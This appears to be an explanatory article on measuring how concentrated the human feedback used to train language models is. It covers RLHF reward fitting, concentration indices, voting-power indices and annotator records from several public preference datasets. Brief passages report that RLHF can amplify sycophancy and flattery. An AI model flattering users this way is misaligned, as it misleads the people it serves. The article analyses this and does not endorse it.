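# Measuring how concentrated the human feedback behind an AI model is

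## How human feedback trains a model, and what concentrated influence means

Large language models first learn by predicting the next word in very large collections of text. At that stage, a model can continue almost any document but does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers train it further on human judgments of its responses. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It relies on annotators (also called labelers or raters), people a developer pays or recruits to judge a model's outputs. There are few annotators compared with the people who use the model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with a team of about 40 contractors.

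Influence concentration is the degree to which a few sources account for the feedback's total effect on the model. A source can be a person, a firm that supplies annotators, a set of written guidelines or an automated score. Measuring concentration requires more than counting how much data each source supplied, because some judgments affect the model more than others.

### From a judgment to a behaviour

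OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three steps. First, contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained its existing model, GPT-3, to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Second, contractors ranked alternative responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that scores responses as the contractors would. Third, the language model generated responses to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. These prompts had no human labels, so human judgment affected the third step only through the reward model.

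The basic record in this process is the preference comparison: someone looked at two responses to a prompt and judged one of them better. To get from comparisons to scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of responses A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the logistic function of the score difference. Scores of 3 and 2 differ by 1 and give a probability of about 73% that an annotator prefers A. Scores of 103 and 102 give the same 73%, because adding a constant to every score does not change the probabilities (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Fitting a reward model means working backward from annotators' choices to score differences. If 80 of 100 annotators prefer A, the difference that fits best is the natural logarithm of 80/20, about 1.39. In practice, an algorithm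 adjusts the reward model to reduce a penalty. For each comparison, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if that probability was 73% and 1.31 if it was 27%.

This calculation does not depend on who made each choice. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that the method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. When people want different things, fitting the reward model amounts to a vote. Under idealised conditions (unlimited comparisons, and a model free to give each response any score), the reward model ranks responses by their Borda score, the probability that a random annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes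 from this that pooling many evaluators does not recover a neutral "human preference". The scores also reflect how the developer sampled the comparisons and which formula it fitted.

The reinforcement learning step can then exaggerate the result of the vote. Developers train the language model to earn a high score, minus a penalty for drifting away from its starting behaviour. A coefficient, β, sets the size of the penalty and is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows that when opinion is split between two responses, the optimal model raises the odds in favour of the majority's choice to the power 1/β. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer A, and the starting model produces A and B equally often. With β at 0.1, the annotators' odds of 4 to 1 become 4 to the tenth power, or roughly a million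 to one, in the model's output, so the model gives response A 99.9999% of the time. A real training run may stop well short of that optimum, but it generally pushes the model in the same direction. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a related result, that any trait overrepresented among high-scoring responses becomes more common as optimisation gets stronger.

Not all feedback works this way. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Ordinary users who give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings mark one response as good or bad without comparing it with another. An AI judge is a language model that compares responses in place of a person, usually by following written principles.

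### What counts as a source

In their paper on InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues identified several groups they were aligning the model to. One was the contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, whom OpenAI had hired through Upwork and Scale AI. The researchers also counted themselves, because they had written the labelling instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. They included OpenAI's customers as well, because customers' prompts determined what the contractors saw.

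AI judges add another level. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human labels for harmlessness with the choices of a language model that followed about ten written principles. Reward signals, meaning any scores that training pushes the model to raise, also add a level. Developers usually combine several, and OpenAI states in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the set of signals and their relative weights shape the behaviour at the end of training.

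| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Person | One of the roughly 40 InstructGPT contractors |
| Group | Contractors living in Southeast Asia |
| Supplying firm | Scale AI |
| AI judge | The model that picked the less harmful response in Constitutional AI |
| Guideline author | The researchers who wrote the InstructGPT labelling instructions |
| Reward signal | A score built from ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings |

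The same records can look dispersed at one level and concentrated at another. About 40 people made the InstructGPT comparisons, but they worked through two firms and followed one set of instructions. A concentration figure is therefore hard to interpret unless its author says which level it measures.

Guideline authors are the easiest source to overlook, since a log of who labelled what doesn't include them. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023) reviewed 50 papers that used human feedback to steer language models and found at least 13 in which the authors did part of the work themselves, such as writing example prompts, defining a constitution or evaluating outputs. Developers also decide who becomes an annotator and whether to remove annotators who give too many unexpected answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists both among the choices that technical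 reports often justify only in part or not at all. OpenAI selected its InstructGPT contractors partly by how often they agreed with the researchers on a labelling task. A preference the researchers held could therefore enter the data through many contractors, each of whom would appear in the log as a separate person.

### Label share, influence and share of a behaviour

A source's *label share* is the fraction of all feedback records that it supplied. It is simple to compute if the records exist, but it depends on what counts as a record. An annotator who ranks nine responses to one prompt has produced one record if each ranking counts as a record, or 36 if each pairwise comparison does. For an annotator who ranks four responses, the counts are one and six.

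A source's *influence* is how much a stated result would change if someone removed or altered that source's feedback. The result might be a score, a ranking of models or the frequency of some behaviour. It has to be specified because a source can have a lot of influence on one result and none on another.

The *share of a behaviour* that traces to a source is the part of that behaviour that would be absent without the source. A behaviour here is something the finished model does, such as apologising or recommending a doctor.

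A made-up dataset of 1,000 comparisons shows how much a contributor's share of the data can differ from its influence on the model. Firm X supplies 900 comparisons between short and long answers to everyday questions, and its annotators choose the short answer 80% of the time. Firm Y supplies 80 comparisons of the same kind, also with an 80% preference for short answers. The last 20 come from one annotator, P, who works on medical questions and prefers the answer that recommends seeing a doctor in 16 of them. To keep the arithmetic simple, the reward model learns one score gap for brevity and a separate one for recommending a doctor, each starting at zero. Both gaps come out at 1.39 because both are learned from an 80/20 split.

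If we remove Firm X and refit, the brevity gap depends only on Firm Y's 80 records, which still split 80/20, so the gap stays at 1.39. If we remove P instead, the gap for recommending a doctor falls to zero. Suppose the finished language model recommends a doctor in 400 of 1,000 medical test answers, and a model trained without P's records does so in 100. Then 300 of the 400 recommendations, or 75%, are due to P's records.

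| Source | Label share | Change in brevity gap if removed | Change in doctor gap if removed | Share of doctor recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm X | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Firm Y | 8% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Annotator P | 2% | 0 | −1.39 | 75% |

Firm X has nine-tenths of the labels but, by this test, no influence on either gap. That is a little misleading, because removing both firms together eliminates the brevity gap. Each firm appears to have no influence on that gap only because the other is there to replace the first. P's influence depends on which result is measured. If medical questions make up 1% of what users ask, removing P's records would hardly change a satisfaction score averaged over all users.

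An annotator's share of the labels can also differ from their influence on the model for other reasons. Most comparisons in the InstructGPT data were labelled by a single contractor, to save money, so on an unusual kind of prompt there might be no other annotator's labels to counter one person's taste. Comparisons also affect a model unequally. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO weights each one by how wrongly the model currently orders the two responses. The weight is 0.88 if the model's implicit scores favour the rejected response by 2, and 0.12 if they favour the chosen response by 2. The Bradley–Terry penalty for reward models has the same property. An annotator whose choices the model already predicts therefore has little effect per label, while one who keeps contradicting it has much more, at least until the model adapts or other annotators' labels counteract theirs.

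Constitutional AI is the extreme case of influence without labels. RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human preference labels. Bai and colleagues kept human labels for helpfulness but replaced those for harmlessness with the verdicts of an AI judge guided by a list of principles, which they say were chosen in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research purposes. Whoever wrote the list has a label share of zero, yet rewording one principle could change the judge's verdict on a large part of the harmlessness data.

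A behaviour can also spread beyond the setting it was trained in, so where it appears does not reliably show where it came from. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that one optional personality setting in ChatGPT accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Neither figure is a label share. The 66.7% is also not exactly the share of the behaviour that traces to that setting's reward signal, because the habit had spread to other responses, and some of the remaining third of mentions probably came from the same signal.

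### Concentration is not bias, disagreement or error

Concentration describes how many sources a model's behaviour depends on, not whether those sources were right. Whether it is a fault depends on what the model is for. If one careful pharmacologist judged every answer about drug doses, the feedback on doses would be as concentrated as possible, but it might well be better than the pooled guesses of a thousand untrained people.

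Many independent people can share the same systematic bias. For *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors to compare summaries of Reddit posts. They tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models converged on the longest length allowed. People preferred the largest model's summaries to the human-written ones 70% of the time, and 65% after a correction for length. The models could learn the preference for length without any single contractor dominating the feedback, and hiring 800 more contractors with the same preference would not have prevented it. Lambert names flattery and formatting habits as other preferences that models learn this way.

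The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgments that people make under particular instructions, in a cultural context and often under time pressure, so two reasonable annotators can reach different answers. A model trained on divided opinion can still give very uniform answers. In the 80/20 case that Slocum and colleagues analysed, the optimal model would give the majority's answer almost every time, even if the labels came from 100 people who each supplied 1% of them. Uniform output is therefore poor evidence that a few people supplied the feedback.

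An error is a label that the annotator would take back on reflection, such as a misreading or a careless click. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) cites noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets, but notes that preference data have no true label to check against, which makes it hard to tell an error from an honest minority view. Spreading the work over more people helps against errors if several people judge each comparison and their errors are independent. For example, if five annotators each err independently 20% of the time, their majority vote is wrong about 6% of the time. Voting does not reduce a bias that all five share.

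## Indices of concentration, from label shares to effective numbers

A label share describes one source at a time. To compare two datasets, or one dataset in successive years, an auditor needs a number that summarises all the shares. Economists use such numbers for firms in a market, ecologists for species in a habitat and political scientists for parties in a parliament. Researchers who study blockchains (shared ledgers that no single operator should control) have compared many of them, because a blockchain can have thousands of participants and still depend on a few. *SoK* (2022), a survey of that research, found no consensus on how to apply them. No index has become standard for human feedback either, so the calculations for annotators that follow are illustrations based on existing indices.

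Suppose a developer has 100,000 preference comparisons from 200 people. Twenty of them each supply 4,000 comparisons (4% of the total). The other 180 share the remaining 20% equally, or about 111 each. One firm employs the 20 and a second firm employs the 180. The numbers are invented, though at least one real dataset resembles them.

### Top shares and the smallest majority

The simplest index is the top-k share, the sum of the k largest shares. Economists call it a concentration ratio and usually take the top three, four or five, according to *SoK* (2025), a more recent survey of blockchain measures. In the example, the top-5 share is 20% and the top-20 share is 80%. The result depends heavily on k and does not reflect how the remaining labels are divided. The top-5 share would still be 20% if the other 80,000 comparisons came from 80,000 different people.

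Another approach is to fix the share and count the people. The Nakamoto coefficient, a term from blockchain research, is the smallest number of parties who together hold more than half of a resource. Here it is 13 people, since 12 at 4% each reach only 48%. At the level of firms it is 1. The count is easy to explain to a non-specialist, but large changes in the shares may move it little or not at all. If one of the 20 prolific annotators took over the work of all 180 occasional ones, that person's share would rise from 4% to 24%, but the coefficient would fall only from 13 to 8.

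### The HHI and the effective number of sources

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) uses every share. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the fractions that each source supplied, then

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The 20 large shares contribute 20 × 0.04² = 0.032, and the 180 small ones add about 0.0002. The total, about 0.032, is the probability that two comparisons drawn at random with replacement came from the same person.

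The effective number of sources is 1 divided by the HHI. It is the number of contributors with equal shares that would produce the same HHI. In the example, it is about 31, although 200 people did the work. For the two firms, the HHI is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and the effective number is about 1.5.

A dataset can have a moderate effective number even when one source dominates. *Statistical Confidence in Mining Power Estimates for PoW Blockchains* (2024) derives the lowest possible HHI when the largest of n sources has share s₁. It is s₁² + (1 − s₁)²/(n − 1), which approaches s₁² as n grows. Any dataset in which one source has over half the labels therefore has an HHI above 0.25, but an HHI above 0.25 does not show that such a source exists. Four firms with 32%, 26%, 21% and 21% of the labels have an HHI of about 0.26, and so does a dataset in which one firm has 51% and thousands of tiny contributors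 supply the rest. The effective number is just under 4 in both cases.

The HHI also depends on knowing which accounts belong to the same person. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023), a study of the Ethereum blockchain, lists several payment addresses for one operator, Stakefish. An annotator could likewise have several accounts. If two of the 4% accounts in the example belong to one person, the HHI rises by twice the product of their shares, or 0.0032, and the effective number falls from 31 to 28.

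### Hill numbers

The effective number of sources belongs to a family that ecologists call Hill numbers, after Mark Hill, who described it in 1973. The Hill number of order q is

D_q = (s₁^q + s₂^q + … + sₙ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

A higher q gives more weight to the large shares. Order 0 counts every contributor equally, which gives an effective number of 200 in the example. Order 2 gives 1 divided by the HHI, or 31. As q grows without limit, the result approaches 1 divided by the largest share, or 25. The formula is undefined at q = 1, but its limit there is e raised to the Shannon entropy, which is the sum of −s × ln(s) over all sources. This limit is 51 in the example.

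*SoK* (2022) observes that large entities affect the HHI more and small ones affect Shannon entropy more. In the example, if the second firm replaces its 180 annotators with 1,800 who together still produce 20% of the labels, the order-2 number rises only from 31.0 to 31.2, while the order-1 number rises from 51 to 81. A developer using the order-1 number could therefore report a large gain in diversity by recruiting many people who each do very little.

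In a more extreme case, one firm supplies 51% of the feedback and a million users supply equal shares of the rest. The order-1 number is about 1,740, while the order-2 number is 3.8. Publishing several orders together avoids having to choose between them, and takes almost no extra work once someone has tabulated the shares.

### Why the Gini coefficient can mislead

The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the shares are. It is the average absolute difference between two randomly chosen sources' contributions, divided by twice the mean contribution. If the sources form two groups and contribute equally within each, the Gini is the top group's share of the labels minus its share of the sources. Among the 200 annotators, 10% supplied 80% of the labels, so the Gini is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.70. For the two firms, it is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.30.

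So the Gini falls by more than half when we measure across two firms instead of 200 people, even though the feedback is far more concentrated at the firm level. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025) criticises the Gini's use in blockchain research for this reason. When a single entity supplies all the labels, concentration is at its maximum, but the Gini is zero because there is no other entity to compare it with. The Gini is also zero when two firms supply half the labels each.

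*SoK* (2025) points out that the Gini coefficient takes zero values into account. If the developer had signed up 1,000 annotators and 800 of them never completed a task, including those 800 would raise the Gini from 0.70 to 0.94. The HHI would not change, because the square of a zero share is zero.

| Index | By person | By firm |
|---|---|---|
| Largest share | 4% | 80% |
| Top-5 share | 20% | 100% (only two firms) |
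| Smallest group with a majority | 13 | 1 |
| HHI | 0.032 | 0.68 |
| Hill number, order 0 | 200 | 2 |
| Hill number, order 1 | 51 | 1.6 |
| Effective number (order 2) | 31 | 1.5 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.70 | 0.30 |

### How much information the labels carry

Every index in the table depends only on how many comparisons each source supplied, not on how similar one person's judgments are to each other. People have stable tastes, so each additional judgment from the same person adds less information about the population. If 4,000 judgments by one annotator varied as much as single judgments by 4,000 strangers, concentration would not reduce what a developer could learn about the population.

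Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of one household. In 1965, Leslie Kish coined the term *design effect* for the variance of an estimate under the actual sampling scheme divided by its variance for a simple random sample of the same size. Dividing the number of records by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

To apply this to comparisons, suppose each one offers a short and a long answer, and the developer wants to know how often the population would choose the short one. Let N be the number of comparisons, σ² the variance of a single judgment and ρ (rho) the correlation between two judgments by the same person. The variance of the average is the sum of the covariances of all pairs of judgments, divided by N². Each judgment paired with itself contributes σ². Two different judgments by one person contribute ρσ². Two judgments by different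 people contribute nothing if those people are independent. An annotator with m judgments has m(m − 1) pairs of different judgments, and the sum of m² over all annotators is N² × HHI. The variance of the average is therefore

(σ²/N) × [1 + ρ(N × HHI − 1)]

The part in square brackets is the design effect. A correlation of ρ = 0.05 is not strong. If the population splits evenly between short and long answers, individual annotators' rates of choosing the short one have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points at this ρ. In the example, N × HHI is about 3,222, so the design effect is about 162, and the 100,000 comparisons carry as much information about the average preference as about 617 independent ones. The 95% margin of error is roughly 4 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points for 100,000 independent judgments.

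More labels from the same annotators would barely increase the effective sample size. If every annotator doubled their output, it would rise from 617 to 619, and as long as their shares stay the same, it can never exceed 1/(ρ × HHI), or about 621. In the worst case, where ρ is 1, each annotator always makes the same choice, so a second judgment from the same person adds nothing. The effective sample size is then 1/HHI, or 31, which is the effective number of sources.

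The developer could get a better estimate by discarding data. Keeping only 111 comparisons from each of the 200 people leaves 22,200 comparisons, but their effective sample size is about 3,400, because every person now counts equally. Averaging each person's judgments first and then averaging across people gives a similar result without discarding data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) uses this two-step average as a check, so that prolific annotators do not dominate its results for each category of question. The two-step average differed from the ordinary average by less than one point per category. Reweighting changes an estimate only if heavy contributors differ from light ones, but it can make the estimate more precise in either case.

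### What the calculation assumes

The calculation makes the substantial assumption that the 200 annotators are independent random draws from the population whose preference matters. Random selection is only one of the options that *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* lists for choosing annotators. If only English-speaking contractors took part, even a large effective sample size would not make up for the people left out.

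The formula also assumes that ρ is the same for everyone, that every judgment has the same variance, and that people who label a lot do not differ systematically in taste from people who label a little. The ρ of 0.05 is only an example. With ρ at 0.01 the effective sample size would be about 3,000, and with ρ at 0.2 it would be 155. A developer can estimate ρ only if the records identify each annotator.

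The weakest assumption is probably that different people's judgments are independent, since annotators at one firm often follow the same training and instructions. If judgments by two people at the same firm have a correlation of 0.01, while those by the same person still have a correlation of 0.05, the effective sample size drops from 617 to about 123. This small correlation matters so much because about 65% of random pairs of comparisons come from two different people at the same firm, while only 3% come from the same person.

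The figure of 617 applies to one average, so it does not mean that a developer could train an equally good reward model on just 617 comparisons. The full dataset covers many prompts and many features of a response, and the correlation could differ for each. Where nearly everyone agrees, such as on whether a sum is correct, annotators might differ so little that concentration does little harm.

### Why share is not power

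Shares can also mislead because a source's effect on a decision need not be proportional to its share. Suppose three voters have weights of 49, 49 and 2, and a motion needs 51 votes to pass. Any two voters can pass it but none can do so alone, so the voter with 2 votes has as much power as the others. *Voting power*, a mathematics blog post, calculates the two best-known power indices for this case, and both give every voter one third. The HHI of the weights is 0.48, which suggests about two effective voters, while the HHI of their power is one third, which corresponds to three.

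The Banzhaf index depends on how often a voter is decisive, meaning that the result would change if that voter switched sides. With three voters, the other two can vote in four ways (yes–yes, yes–no, no–yes and no–no). The third is decisive in the two cases where those two disagree, so each voter has a one-half probability of being decisive. Dividing each probability by the sum of all three gives each voter an index of one third. Lionel Penrose proposed the underlying measure in 1946, and the lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965.

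The Shapley–Shubik index is instead based on every possible order in which voters could join a motion. In each order, the pivotal voter is the one whose support first brings the total up to the required number. With three voters there are six orders, and each voter is pivotal in two. Some methods that assign credit to individual training records use the same mathematics, the Shapley value.

Real institutions have overlooked the difference between votes and power. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) gives the example of the European Community's Council of Ministers between 1958 and 1972. France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, Luxembourg had 1, and a decision needed 12. Luxembourg had 6% of the votes but could never change an outcome, because its vote would matter only if the other countries cast exactly 11 votes in favour, and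 each of them had an even number of votes.

At the other extreme, a voter with 51% of the weight has all the power under majority rule, no matter how many small voters share the other 49% (Napel 2017, *Voting Power*). Power approaches proportionality with weight as a voting body grows, but only if every individual's weight becomes negligible and certain other conditions hold. In the 200-person example, not every weight is negligible yet. If the annotators voted on a single question with one vote per comparison, a prolific annotator would have 36 times as many votes as an occasional one, but only about 17 times the chance of being decisive.

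The two indices can also differ sharply. Suppose one shareholder has 400 votes and 600 others have one each. The Shapley–Shubik index gives the large shareholder about two thirds of the power. The Banzhaf index assumes that each small shareholder votes yes or no independently with equal probability. Their votes then nearly cancel out, so the large shareholder is decisive almost every time. Napel recommends the Banzhaf approach for yes-or-no votes on proposals from an outsider who does not adapt to the voters, and Shapley–Shubik when the proposals depend on the voters' preferences. A single round of comparisons is closer to the outsider case, because annotators choose between responses they did not write. Later rounds are less clear, since the model will have adapted to earlier choices.

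How closely voting power describes a trained model depends partly on how hard the developer optimises. Reward models do not apply a majority rule directly, since a source that switches sides changes the fitted score a little, whatever the other sources chose. But the reinforcement learning step can turn a small majority into a large one, because at its optimum it raises the odds to the power 1/β. Suppose three sources supply 49%, 49% and 2% of the comparisons between two responses, each source is unanimous, and the two large ones disagree. With β at 0.01 and an even starting point, the 51–49 split makes the optimal model choose the more popular response about 98% of the time. If the 2% source switched sides, the model would choose that response only about 2% of the time. With β at 0.1, the same switch would reduce the response's share from about 60% to about 40%.

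These indices measure *a priori* power, the power that the rules alone would give each voter if nobody knew anything about the voters' opinions. They do not predict who will decide a particular issue. The Banzhaf calculation also assumes that everyone votes independently, so an auditor cannot add up annotators' power to get their employer's power. Felsenthal and Machover calculate that in the 1958 Council, the separate probabilities of being decisive for France, Germany and Belgium add up to 0.8125, but if the three had agreed always to vote together, their bloc's probability would have been 0.75. In other cases a bloc gains power. The 20 prolific annotators each have 4%, but if their employer's instructions made them all choose alike, the firm would win every vote.

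### When a crowd's pooled opinion becomes accurate

Annotators may also influence each other before they record a label, for example when they discuss difficult cases in a shared chat room. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2010), the economists Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson analyse how such conversations affect a group's accuracy. In their model, everyone is trying to estimate the same true value, and each person starts with a noisy estimate of it. In every round, people replace their estimate with a weighted average of the estimates of those they listen to, possibly including themselves, and the weights never change.

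If everyone is connected and their opinions settle, the group reaches a consensus that is a weighted average of the starting opinions. A person's influence is their weight in that average, and it is high if influential people listen to them. For example, suppose person 1 listens equally to persons 2 and 3, person 2 listens only to person 1, and person 3 listens only to person 2. Their influence weights are 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5.

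Golub and Jackson proved that as a group grows, its members' opinions converge to the truth if and only if the largest individual influence shrinks to zero. The theorem requires that the starting opinions are independent, lie in a bounded range and are correct on average. Their variances must stay above some fixed minimum, so that no one starts out almost perfectly informed. The opinions must also eventually settle for every group size.

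The HHI helps explain the result. If every starting opinion has variance σ², the variance of the consensus is σ² times the sum of the squared influence weights, which is an HHI of influence. That sum lies between the square of the largest weight and the largest weight itself, so it goes to zero exactly when the largest weight does. If the 200 annotators' influence matched their label shares, the error in their pooled opinion would have a standard deviation of 0.18σ, compared with 0.07σ if their influence were equal.

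Adding people does not necessarily reduce the largest influence. Suppose 199 annotators each give equal weight to their own opinion and a lead reviewer's, while the lead gives equal weight to all 200 people. The lead's influence is 33%, and each annotator's is about 0.3%. With a million annotators, the lead would still have about a third. *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds* (2013) describes the general pattern, in which accuracy fails if every newcomer gives a constant fraction of their attention to the same person.

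Golub and Jackson show that a crowd cannot become reliably accurate as it grows if a group of limited size keeps receiving a substantial share of everyone's attention, directly or through others. The people who write labelling guidelines could be such a group if annotators defer to them, but they do not appear in a log of label shares.

The order in which people act also matters. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) models people who act one after another instead of all at once. Their beliefs again converge to the truth only if nobody has undue influence, but the order in which they act creates an asymmetry that prevents this convergence on most natural networks. Similarly, if annotators in a queue can see earlier verdicts, the first few verdicts might affect all the later ones.

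The theorem applies to preferences only if there is a single value to estimate, such as the average preference of a stated population. It does not resolve a conflict between two groups who want different things. Agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy. Golub and Jackson found that how quickly a group approaches consensus is unrelated to whether the consensus is right, so annotators who quickly agree may have adopted the lead reviewer's mistake.

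## Records of who supplied the feedback

Developers rarely publish how many labels each annotator supplied, but for several datasets the published figures are enough to calculate a top share or put limits on the effective number of sources. The effective numbers given here are illustrative calculations from those figures, and the datasets' creators did not report them.

### Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data

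*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes about 162,000 preference comparisons that Anthropic collected and many other developers have since used. Annotators chatted with a model that offered two responses at each turn. They chose the more helpful and honest response in conversations about ordinary tasks, and the more harmful one in red-teaming conversations, where they tried to provoke bad behaviour.

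Anthropic recruited annotators on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. The researchers evaluated only the most prolific annotators, roughly 20 people who together accounted for about 80% of the data. They judged these people mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and kept working with the ones they selected. They also hired people through the freelancing site Upwork, but Mechanical Turk supplied about 80% of the data. The two 80% figures match by coincidence.

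These proportions match the invented example of 200 annotators, so the effective number of people was again at most about 31, however many others took part. It was lower if the 20 contributed unequally. The effective number of recruitment platforms was about 1.5, out of two. The figure for people describes the data when the team reviewed its workforce, which changed afterwards, so the finished dataset may be more or less concentrated.

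The researchers did not screen annotators for agreement. When they later compared their own labels with the annotators' on about 320 test examples, the labels matched only about 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Yet the reward models trained on helpfulness data alone were very well calibrated. When a model gave a response an 80% chance of being preferred, annotators preferred it about 80% of the time. Models trained on helpfulness and harmlessness data together were slightly underconfident.

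These results are compatible because calibration compares the model with the annotators, not with the researchers. Suppose that for every pair of responses, annotators choose A 80% of the time and researchers choose it 72% of the time, independently of each other. The two groups have similar tastes, but they agree on only about 63% of individual choices (0.8 × 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.28). If instead the annotators are unanimous about every pair and the researchers unanimously take the other side on 37% of them, agreement is again 63%, but the two groups have a real conflict. A model that correctly predicts how often annotators choose each response is perfectly calibrated in both cases.

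The agreement rate alone is not enough to tell which case is closer to the truth. At least some of the disagreement may come from habits that annotators shared. Bai and colleagues mention that annotators often preferred responses with broken web links, even though they had been instructed that lying isn't helpful.

Concentration need not harm calibration either. Bai and colleagues tested calibration on held-out comparisons from the same dataset, so the same people probably dominated both the training and test data. A model that had learned the tastes of 20 people would do well on this test. Bai and colleagues say that the scores predict what users will prefer only if the annotators represent those users well.

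Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, count more than 200 models trained on the dataset, so the judgments of this small workforce have spread widely. They audited the text of the conversations, not the contributors, but found that people had very different ideas of harm. Some annotators tried to provoke the model with questions about alphabet soup, and others with questions about violent crime. Anthropic had left "harmful" undefined to encourage variety. Because a few people did most of the work, that choice probably gave their personal definitions more weight than detailed rules would have.

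### Selecting annotators who agree

OpenAI screened the contractors for InstructGPT much more closely. Ouyang and colleagues kept the team to about 40 people so that the researchers could communicate intensively with contractors working on the task full-time. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model responses, wrote answers to sensitive prompts and stated which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and scored the written answers. They used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flags, 75% on rankings and 6 out of 7 for the written answers, but made the final selection subjectively.

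The effective number of people behind the InstructGPT comparisons was at most about 40. Ouyang and colleagues thank the contractors by name but do not report how many comparisons each one made. Their demographic figures come from the 19 contractors who answered a voluntary survey, so each person accounts for about 5 percentage points. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found no further information about annotators for GPT-4 or later work.

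OpenAI limited concentration among the customers who wrote prompts by accepting at most 200 prompts from each. Customers in the reward model's training data contributed 5.35 prompts each on average, which implies roughly 5,000 customers. A group of about 40 contractors judged the responses to all of those prompts.

Developers can also select for agreement after collecting the labels. The chipmaker Nvidia did this for HelpSteer2, a 2024 dataset in which annotators scored responses from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Wang, Dong and colleagues report in *HelpSteer2* that about 1,000 people in the United States took part, five times as many as for Nvidia's previous dataset. At least three people scored each response. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more people scored it. Nvidia then kept only the three sets of scores that agreed most.

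Suppose five annotators give a response helpfulness scores of 0, 1, 3, 4 and 4, which average 2.4. Keeping only the three closest scores, 3, 4 and 4, raises the average to about 3.7. This filter removes the two low scores, and the remaining scores don't show whether those two annotators were careless or had noticed a problem.

The labelling contractor also removed the work of annotators whom it considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others. In total, the filtering discarded about half of all annotations. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, partly because Nvidia and the contractor clarified the instructions. It reached 0.79 after Nvidia dropped about another tenth of the samples, on which annotators still disagreed too much. The high agreement in the finished data is therefore partly a result of the filtering.

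Such disagreement is common. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that HelpSteer2 annotators favoured different responses in 24% of pairs, not counting pairs where no annotator had more than a slight preference. Nvidia used the three-closest rule again for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). That dataset excludes samples where large disagreement remained, on the grounds that the task was too subjective or the annotators had missed something. Excluding samples for either reason could discard an honest minority view.

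### Label shares in open datasets

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) published Anthropic's red-teaming data with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Each of the 38,961 attacks has an anonymous number for the person who made it, so readers can calculate each person's share exactly. About 50 of the 324 participants made roughly 80% of the attacks, so the effective number of people was at most about 77. Some participants worked from templates, such as repeatedly asking for an insulting term, starting with a given letter, for some group. Most participants were paid per set of five conversations, which rewarded speed. Counting attacks gives templated ones full weight, even though the hundredth use of a template adds very little information.

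Volunteer projects can be just as uneven. OpenAssistant, an effort to build an open chatbot, attracted more than 13,500 volunteers who wrote messages, rated them and ranked replies. They completed over 625,000 tasks, an average of about 46 each. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) show that a small number of "power users" contributed a significant proportion of the dataset, and warn that this probably over-represents those users' values and interests. The project awarded points and ranked contributors on leaderboards, which may have encouraged a few enthusiasts to do more. Of the 270 people who answered a survey, 89% identified as male.

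A developer can prevent much of this by limiting how much feedback each person gives. PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, contains 8,011 conversations from 1,500 participants in 75 countries, or about five per participant.

MultiPref is among the most useful public datasets for studying individual annotators, because it records who made each judgment. It has 10,461 comparisons, and *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that two people with graduate degrees in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each one, all drawn from a pool of 227. Nobody judged the same comparison twice, so no one could supply more than 25% of the annotations. If all 227 had contributed equally, each would have supplied about 184 of the 41,844 annotations.

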